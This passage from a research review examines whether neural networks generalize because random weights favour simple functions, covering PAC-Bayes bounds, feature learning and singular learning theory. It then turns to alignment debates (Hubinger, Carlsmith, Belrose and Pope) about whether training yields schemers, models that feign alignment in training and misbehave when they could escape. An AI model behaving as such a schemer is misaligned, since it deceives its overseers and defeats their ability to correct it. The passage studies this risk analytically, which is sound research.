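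Peleg and Hein found a flaw in the comparison. Chiang's group had started SGD from weights so large that the gradients almost vanished once the network classified every example correctly, so training stopped early. Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 networks by SGD and 2,000 by guessing, all fitting the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, the SGD networks classified 83.6% of new images correctly and the guessed networks 82.8%. With standard starting weights, the SGD networks reached 96.3%, while the guessed networks stayed about the same.

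A coin flip would score 50%, so the random networks did much better than chance without using gradients. But the networks trained with SGD made less than a quarter as many errors. Greater width improved the SGD-trained networks but had little effect on the random ones, which also points to a bias in the training method.

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, study matrix factorization, a simplified model in which the learner reconstructs a table of numbers from partial measurements by multiplying several smaller tables together. They prove that guessing becomes no better than ignoring the data as these smaller tables get wider. Gradient descent still works in that case, and adding layers improves guessing until it is perfect.

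The amount of data may explain much of the disagreement. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. They estimated how many settings give each combination of training and test accuracy, using a random walk that steers away from combinations it has already visited often. This allowed them to use up to 600 training images in ten classes, far beyond the reach of guessing. For their basic network, the table compares SGD with the most common test accuracy among settings that fit all the training data:

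| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, SGD | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 31.7% | 56.3% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 62.1% | 69.4% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 67.3% | 75.7% |

SGD's lead shrank sharply between 30 and 300 images, though on Fashion-MNIST it grew slightly after that. Full-batch gradient descent did at least as well as SGD in most cases, so the advantage doesn't come from random batches. Mingard and colleagues used 10,000 images in their main test, where SGD had no lead. Their results therefore hold for easy tasks with plentiful data, and don't show that training adds little when data are scarce.

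There is now some theoretical support for the claim that the random learner generalizes. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) considers a ReLU network of width W and depth D, with weights drawn uniformly from all the settings that fit n training examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d could have produced the data, the large network's error on new data is at most wdWD/n, up to constant and logarithmic factors. This is because a large network can contain a small one in a vast number of ways, so functions that a small network can compute take up a large volume of weight space.

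The result confirms the basic idea of Louis's account without assuming infinite width, but its guarantee is weak for networks of ordinary size. If a network of width 10 and depth 2 could label the MNIST digits, wdWD would be about 41,000 for the 1,024-unit network above, and the result would guarantee nothing with 10,000 examples.

### Volumes and flat minima

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measure volumes around networks that SGD has already trained. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate a one in 10^360,000,000 chance that a random draw would land in the surrounding region of nearly identical behavior. Louis's argument depends on how the volumes of competing solutions compare, so this number alone does not count against it. Scherlis and Belrose find that overfitted networks sit in smaller regions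 than networks that generalize well.

They nevertheless consider it "likely false" that training real networks amounts to sampling from the posterior, partly because SGD does not sample correctly within a single low-error region. They endorse the weaker claim that the chance of training ending up in a region is proportional to that region's total prior probability.

Volume also connects Louis's account to an older explanation based on flat minima. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the error. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) describes the view that good solutions lie at flat minima and bad ones at sharp minima. It conjectures that training also reaches good solutions from a much larger volume of starting points than bad ones.

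Flatness is hard to define, however. In a ReLU network, one can multiply one layer's weights by a positive number and divide the next layer's weights by the same number. This leaves the function unchanged but can turn a flat minimum into a sharp one. P(f) avoids this problem because it includes every setting of the weights that produces the function f. Louis's group accepts the conjecture about volumes and offers simplicity as the reason the volumes differ so much.

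### From prior probability to a bound on error

If training samples roughly from the posterior, the prior also limits how large the error can be. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs gets m random training examples right with probability (1 − ε)^m. All functions with an error of at least ε have a combined prior probability of at most 1, so those that fit the training data have a combined prior probability of at most (1 − ε)^m, averaged over training sets.

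Let P(U) be the total prior probability of all functions that fit the training labels. If P(U) is much larger than (1 − ε)^m, bad functions make up only a small part of the posterior.

The exact version comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of a learner that picks functions at random from some distribution Q. If every function in Q fits all m training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples,

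−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1)

Here ε is the average error of functions drawn from Q, and KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(f)/P(f)) over those functions. In the posterior, each function that fits the data has probability P(f)/P(U). The ratio Q(f)/P(f) is therefore always 1/P(U), and the bound becomes

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1)

With m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the second term is about 13. A uniform prior over all two-class labelings gives P(U) = 2^(−10,000), so ln(1/P(U)) is about 6,931 and the bound on the error is 0.50, no better than guessing. The 2019 paper reports a bound of 0.134 for a convolutional network on MNIST, which implies that ln(1/P(U)) is about 1,400. The chance that a random network produces the right labels is then roughly 10⁻⁶²⁰, compared with 10⁻³⁰¹⁰ under the uniform prior.

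The authors calculated bounds for three data sets, each with 10,000 training images and its ten classes merged into two:

| Network | Data | Measured error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | MNIST | 0.023 | 0.134 |
| Convolutional | Fashion-MNIST | 0.071 | 0.175 |
| Convolutional | CIFAR10 | 0.320 | 0.485 |
| Fully connected | MNIST | 0.031 | 0.169 |
| Fully connected | Fashion-MNIST | 0.070 | 0.188 |
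| Fully connected | CIFAR10 | 0.341 | 0.518 |

The bounds are much higher for CIFAR10, the hardest data set, than for the others, and like the measured errors, they rise when the researchers randomize more of the labels. But the bound for the convolutional network on MNIST is almost six times the measured error, and the bound for the fully connected network on CIFAR10 is higher than the error from random guessing.

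The CIFAR10 figure of 0.518 implies that ln(1/P(U)) is about 7,280, which is more than the uniform prior's 6,931. If this estimate is right, random networks of this kind are less likely than coin flips to produce the correct labels, yet the trained network labels about two thirds of new images correctly. The estimate may be wrong, since two ways of approximating ln P(U) differed by up to about 10% on sets of 1,000 images, and an error that large could reverse the comparison. Either way, the bound does not explain why this network generalizes.

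Valle-Pérez and Louis developed the approach further in 2020. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, compare the bound with measures calculated from the trained weights and show that many of these measures are fragile. For example, changing Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 can reverse the trend in the path norm, a measure of the size of the weights, while the network's accuracy hardly changes. Another measure gives almost the same values for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The bound based on P(U) ranks the data sets correctly and roughly follows how the error falls as the training set grows.

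The bound is robust partly because it doesn't depend on the optimizer or most other training settings. Zhang and Louis acknowledge that it therefore can't show how training itself improves generalization.

Louis's group has also used Gaussian processes to study double descent, in which the error on new data rises as the number of weights approaches the number of training examples, then falls again as the network grows. They attribute the peak to the difference between a finite network and its infinitely wide limit. This difference shrinks as the network gets wider.

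### Feature learning

Feature learning means a network changes its internal representations during training to suit the task. Infinitely wide networks in the usual Gaussian-process limit don't do this, so the estimates behind both the SGD comparison and the error bound leave it out.

The omission is serious on some tasks. *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London et al., 2025), which Louis co-wrote, compares ordinary networks with their neural tangent kernels, which keep the networks' initial features fixed. On staircase functions such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where each term builds on the one before, the networks' error fell orders of magnitude below the kernels' after about 1,000 training examples. On CIFAR-10, the two errors stayed close up to about 10,000 examples. Image tasks with 10,000 examples, like those in the SGD comparison, may therefore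 be poor tests for a large effect of training.

Göring and colleagues also argue that a large change in a network's representations is not evidence that it has learned useful features. By several standard measures, the representations changed about as much in networks trained on shuffled labels, which contain nothing general to learn, as in networks trained on the real ones. In one case the measure did differ between the two, but the difference disappeared when the researchers rescaled the network's output, though rescaling hardly affected the error. They conclude that existing theories of feature learning describe how strong it is but can't yet explain generalization.

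Feature learning may also help explain why abilities appear suddenly while overall error falls smoothly. In a 2024 model by Yoonsoo Nam, Louis and others, a task consists of many separate skills, some far more common in the data than others. The network learns each skill abruptly, starting with the most common, and the combined error follows a power law.

In *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) study how a single feature emerges in a network with one hidden layer. The task is to compute the parity of a few relevant inputs among many irrelevant ones. With little data, the weights stay close to their random starting distribution, but above a critical amount of data they abruptly align with the relevant inputs.

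A simple theory that replaces the interactions between units with their average effect predicts roughly when this happens, but it underestimates how much the network then improves. It leaves out a feedback loop in which units that already respond to the right inputs receive larger updates and so respond to them even more strongly. With this loop added, the theory matches the measured error.

These networks learn by a noisy form of gradient descent that samples from the Bayesian posterior over weights if it runs for long enough. A finite network can therefore learn features and still sample from the posterior. When a Gaussian process predicts much worse than a trained network, the infinite-width approximation may be wrong even if training still samples functions roughly in proportion to their prior probability.

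## How writers on AI alignment use the results

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system try to do what people want. Two models can behave identically in training and very differently afterwards, so alignment researchers need to know which of the functions that fit the training data a network will learn. They worry most about schemers, or deceptively aligned models, which behave well in training because doing so serves a different goal of their own. A schemer can perform as well in training as an honest model, so which of the two training produces would have to depend on inductive bias.

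Two of Louis's co-authors, Joar Skalse and Vladimir Mikulik, helped start this discussion. In 2019, they worked with Evan Hubinger and others on "Risks from Learned Optimization", which introduced the modern idea of scheming. Skalse and Mikulik also worked with Louis that year on the proof that perceptrons favor low-entropy functions, and Skalse later co-wrote the paper that compared SGD with random sampling. A web search found no public statement by Louis on AI risk or safety.

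Skalse brought the work to LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, by recommending Chris Mingard's summary, "Neural Networks Are Fundamentally Bayesian". He argued that alignment researchers need to understand inductive bias because it is relevant to the risk of mesa-optimization, in which a trained model itself searches for ways to reach a goal.

Most readers concluded that inductive bias comes mainly from the architecture and the initial weights, and that SGD adds little. One commenter first objected that the plots showed large gaps between SGD and random sampling, then roughly estimated the sizes involved and accepted the claim. Rohin Shah, who edited the Alignment Newsletter, also accepted it, but he found the evidence that random networks favor simple functions "suggestive but not conclusive". Later arguments about scheming often relied on both claims.

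### Hubinger's case that schemers are simple

Evan Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, argued that training will produce schemers by default. He considered both high path dependence, where the final model depends on the order in which it learns its abilities, and low path dependence, where training reaches much the same simple solution whatever path it takes.

As evidence for low path dependence, he cited the comparison of SGD with random sampling, and grokking, in which a network does badly on arithmetic problems for a long time and then settles on an exact method. As evidence for high path dependence, he cited copies of the language model BERT that generalized very differently after fine-tuning (further training for a task) on the same data. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

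But training can still end in different solutions under the sampling result. If SGD draws a function at random from the posterior, repeated runs will agree only when a few functions hold most of the probability, as they did for MNIST digits. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith (2023) accordingly notes that the BERT results seem compatible with Mingard's.

For the case of low path dependence, Hubinger asks which kind of model is simplest. He assumes training so thorough that any model that passes must fully understand what its trainers want, and compares three kinds:

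- An internally aligned model has the trainers' goal built in.
- A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what the trainers want and doing it.
- A deceptively aligned model wants something else in the long term and cooperates for now.

In Hubinger's analysis, internally aligned models, corrigibly aligned models and schemers all need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so they differ in complexity only through their goals. The internally aligned model needs a full specification of what the trainers want, and the corrigibly aligned model needs an exact way of identifying it. A schemer can have any long-term goal, including the simplest one. That goal stays the same length as the trainers' objective becomes more complicated, so the schemer eventually becomes the simplest of the three models. Hubinger also gives a counting argument that there is essentially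 one way to have exactly the trainers' goal and a huge number of ways to be a schemer.

Schemers have the disadvantage of spending extra computation to work out that they should cooperate. Hubinger doubts that a bias towards fast computation will prevent schemers, because the smallest networks that can just fit the data tend to generalize worst. He thinks real-world data follow rules that are simple rather than quick to compute. Mingard and colleagues cite a related argument that the laws of physics select mathematically simple functions, but they note that people dispute why a preference for simplicity should work.

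Hubinger says alignment is "some number of bits underwater", meaning training favors schemers by some unknown amount. If each bit halves the probability, a gap of 10 bits means odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favor of a schemer, and a gap of 10,000 bits means odds of about 10³⁰¹⁰ to 1. He thinks something simple might close the smaller gap, while the larger one might require completely different training methods.

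### Carlsmith's fifty parameters

Carlsmith draws a nearly opposite lesson from the sampling result, treating it as weak evidence that the intermediate steps of training don't matter. If the result holds, training acts as though it could jump straight to the final model. Evolution cannot do this, which may be why animals don't have wheels. Carlsmith still guesses that the intermediate steps of training do matter.

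Carlsmith also thinks scheming is more likely if they do. If finished models are compared directly, he expects the schemer's extra reasoning to count against it. He therefore thinks the most likely way to get a schemer is for training to find a suitable goal early and get stuck there. On his view, Mingard's result is mildly reassuring, but Hubinger expects schemers even if the result holds.

Carlsmith also separates several meanings of "simple". One is the length of the network's algorithm when written in a language such as Python. Another is the number of parameters the network uses to implement the algorithm. In a third, which he calls trivial simplicity, "simpler" just means "more probable to begin with", so the claim that simple models are more likely is true by definition. He suspected that the theoretical bound behind Louis's work was trivial in this way, but he found the measurements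 with LZ complexity more substantive.

He then estimates how many parameters a schemer could save by having a simpler goal. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters. But a schemer also has to understand honesty to fake it, so it can save only the parameters needed to turn a concept it already has into a goal.

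To estimate how many parameters a schemer could save by having a simpler goal, Carlsmith supposes that the model has 2^50 concepts (about 10¹⁵), so a 50-bit label can identify any one of them. If each bit takes one parameter and the simplest non-scheming goal has a label of average length, a schemer saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

On the sampling account, a schemer's advantage depends on the number of bits saved, even though 50 parameters are a negligible share of the network's capacity. If a function of complexity K has a probability near 2^(−K), saving 50 bits could make a schemer 2^50 times as likely, a factor of about 10¹⁵. With the slope of 0.32 that Dingle and colleagues estimated for RNA, the factor would still be about 65,000. Carlsmith declines to assume that SGD selects models in proportion to their simplicity. He finds a different reason for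 a simplicity preference most compelling, which is that a simpler algorithm frees parameters for other uses that earn reward. Freeing 50 parameters out of a trillion would hardly help with that.

By the same arithmetic, the advantage disappears if a schemer's extra reasoning takes 50 more bits to specify. Hubinger holds that this reasoning takes more running time but doesn't make the weights more complex, while Carlsmith thinks it may need additional parameters. On the sampling account, the outcome could therefore depend on a difference of a few dozen bits, which is too small for either of them to estimate reliably.

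Carlsmith points out that a very strong preference for simple goals would have an odd consequence. If "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, a model trained only to collect gold coins might end up with that goal instead. He doubts this would happen, partly because he doubts that one can ignore the path training takes.

### The same argument predicts overfitting

*Scheming AIs* also contains a counting argument that doesn't involve simplicity. The argument is that non-schemers need fairly specific goals to earn high reward, while schemers can have almost any long-term goal. There are therefore more kinds of schemer than non-schemer, so training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, in which the many ways to be a schemer are a reason to take the possibility seriously.

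Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks will always overfit. Their example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. With 10,000² = 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers, there are 19,999^100,000,000 possible functions, or about 10^430,100,828. Training on 992 questions still leaves about 10^430,096,561 functions that fit. A function picked uniformly at random from these would get an unseen sum right about one time in 20,000, yet trained networks do generalize.

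Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. Goldstein's group trained networks to fit the training data and fail on other data, and these networks did no better than chance on the test set. Their weights were often close to those of networks that generalized well.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that every possibility gets the same probability when there is no reason to favor any. Under this rule, the answer depends on how one divides the possibilities. They put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1%.

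Carlsmith replied that the fact that networks don't overfit is evidence against schemers only if whatever prevents overfitting also works against scheming. He gives the analogy of a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If all we know is that Bob ate at one of them, a Chinese restaurant is a reasonable guess. If we then learn that Bob went golfing last week, although the city has far more movie theaters than golf courses, we have learned little about where he eats. Carlsmith notes that the leading candidate for what prevents overfitting is a bias towards simple functions, which Hubinger expects to favor schemers.

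Belrose and Pope give reasons to expect the bias to work against schemers. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, but a schemer must change its behavior sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. Carlsmith did not examine these reasons in depth, but he said good evidence of this kind would matter much more than whether counting arguments are sound.

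Whether schemers are simple depends on which measure of complexity suits neural networks, which is disputed, as discussed earlier. A schemer may look simple when judged by program length but looks complex when judged by smoothness. The evidence on functions such as copying and palindromes shows that a short program does not guarantee a high P(f), which weakens Hubinger's argument. Schemers are still not necessarily improbable, because large networks can learn many functions that change sharply.

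### Counting functions, programs or weights

Hubinger agreed that counting functions is a mistake, but said he had never meant to do it. He explained the mistake with points that lie on a straight line. Only one straight line passes through them and a vast number of functions memorize them, so counting functions favors memorization. But many programs draw the line, since one can add any amount of useless code to the shortest one. A proper count includes every program, or every setting of a network's weights, that computes each function.

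The parameter-function map shows why this correction matters. On the sampling account, the odds that training produces a schemer are

(sum of P(f) over schemers that fit the data) / (sum of P(f) over non-schemers that fit the data)

Suppose a million scheming functions each have a prior probability of 10⁻²⁰, and one honest function has a prior probability of 10⁻¹². The scheming functions have a total probability of 10⁻¹⁴, so the honest function is 100 times as likely as all of them combined. In Louis's seven-input network, the probabilities of individual functions range over an estimated 39 orders of magnitude, so counting the functions of each kind is very little help in judging which kind is more likely.

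The sum also creates a problem for Hubinger's method of judging each kind of model by its simplest member. Random networks of ordinary design are about equally likely to produce functions at each level of complexity, so a class with one very simple member could have a lower total probability than a class with many moderately complex members.

Critics doubted that Hubinger was counting weight settings in his talk, because he put the number of internally aligned models at one, and many weight settings compute the same function. Hubinger answered that he had been explaining the argument at a very high level, and that he usually thinks of it as a count over programs, as in Solomonoff induction. The critics objected that gradient descent works nothing like Solomonoff induction. Hubinger accepted that the Solomonoff prior is wrong in many ways, and said one should use whichever prior is closest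 to deep learning and still possible to reason about.

One critic then pointed out that the Gaussian process Louis's group uses to estimate P(f) is already such a prior. Hubinger replied that this was exactly the sort of counting argument he liked, but that it is hard to connect such low-level properties to something like deception, and neither of them offered a calculation.

### Why the experiments can't tell a schemer from an honest model

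The experiments behind the sampling claim could not have settled the matter, because Mingard and colleagues identified each trained network's function by its answers on 100 test images. Skalse explained on LessWrong that the images served only to sort networks into a manageable number of groups, since no two networks would ever match exactly on all possible inputs.

A schemer and an honest model that give the same answers on ordinary test inputs would be in the same group. The experiment measures the group's total probability, which is the same whether schemers make up 1% of it or 99%. Telling them apart would require inputs on which the schemer expects to get away with misbehaving. The networks tested sorted images and had no goals to hide, so the experiments provide no direct evidence about schemers.

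The PAC-Bayes bound in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* also covers only the average error on new inputs from the same source as the training data. A model that misbehaves only in situations that never occur in training can have zero error by that measure.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) identifies a more general gap. Classical learning theory proves that simpler classes of models generalize better, but newer accounts, which measure the simplicity of individual models, have no equivalent proof. The PAC-Bayes bound partly fills this gap by connecting error to prior probability, but it doesn't show that simple functions have high prior probability.

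Current language models also fit the sampling picture less closely than the networks Louis's group tested. Developers train them to predict text before fine-tuning them, so fine-tuning starts from weights that are far from random. Carlsmith counts any lasting effect of training order as evidence that the path matters.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, rates the path to deceptive alignment as "very unlikely to plausible", depending on the model's inductive biases and how people deploy it.

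### Singular learning theory

Some alignment researchers prefer singular learning theory, which also connects simplicity to volume in the space of weights. Sumio Watanabe developed it over more than two decades to describe models in which many settings of the weights have the same effect. Its central quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ. Near a good solution, the volume of weights whose error is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ when ε gets smaller. A low λ therefore means a broad region of low error, and a solution in such a region counts as simple in this theory.

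Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply the theory to alignment. They compare a simple but misaligned solution u with a complex but aligned solution v that fits the data better. If ℓ is the average loss per example, then after n examples the posterior log-odds for u over v are approximately

(λ(v) − λ(u)) · log n − (ℓ(u) − ℓ(v)) · n

The advantage of simplicity grows with log n, while the penalty for a worse fit grows with n. Suppose a misaligned solution has a λ that is 10 lower than the intended solution's and a loss that is 0.01 higher per example. The misaligned solution is then favored until n reaches about 9,100. With too few examples, training can produce a simpler substitute for what people want even if the data specify it exactly.

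This theorem is about Bayesian learning, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which SGD behaved similarly. Transformers learning a regression task first approached a simple solution and later moved to a more complex one that memorized the training tasks. The experiment supports the proposed mechanism, but it doesn't show that simple solutions tend to be misaligned, because here the simple solution was the one that generalized.

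If a schemer fits the data exactly as well as an honest model, the loss term disappears. The log-odds then grow with log n in favor of whichever model has the lower λ, so more data of the same kind would not correct a preference for schemers. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues offer their argument as a proof of concept and do not estimate λ for either kind of model.

Singular learning theory defines simplicity differently from Louis. His measure, LZ complexity, is defined without reference to volume in parameter space, while the local learning coefficient measures how that volume changes with the loss threshold. This makes the coefficient closer to what Carlsmith calls trivial simplicity.

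Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, doubts the theory's significance, especially as an explanation of generalization. A low λ means that a solution fills a broad region, but it doesn't explain why functions with broad regions should suit real problems. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that the theory does not yet provide everything people want from it, including an account of generalization from limited data. He argued that Skalse's alternative also studies singular models and so could count as part of singular learning theory.

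The formula is also exact only in the limit of unlimited data. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that with finite data the errors could be very large, perhaps exponential in the number of parameters. This is a serious problem for the alignment argument, because the misaligned solution is favored only while the number of data points n is below some finite value.
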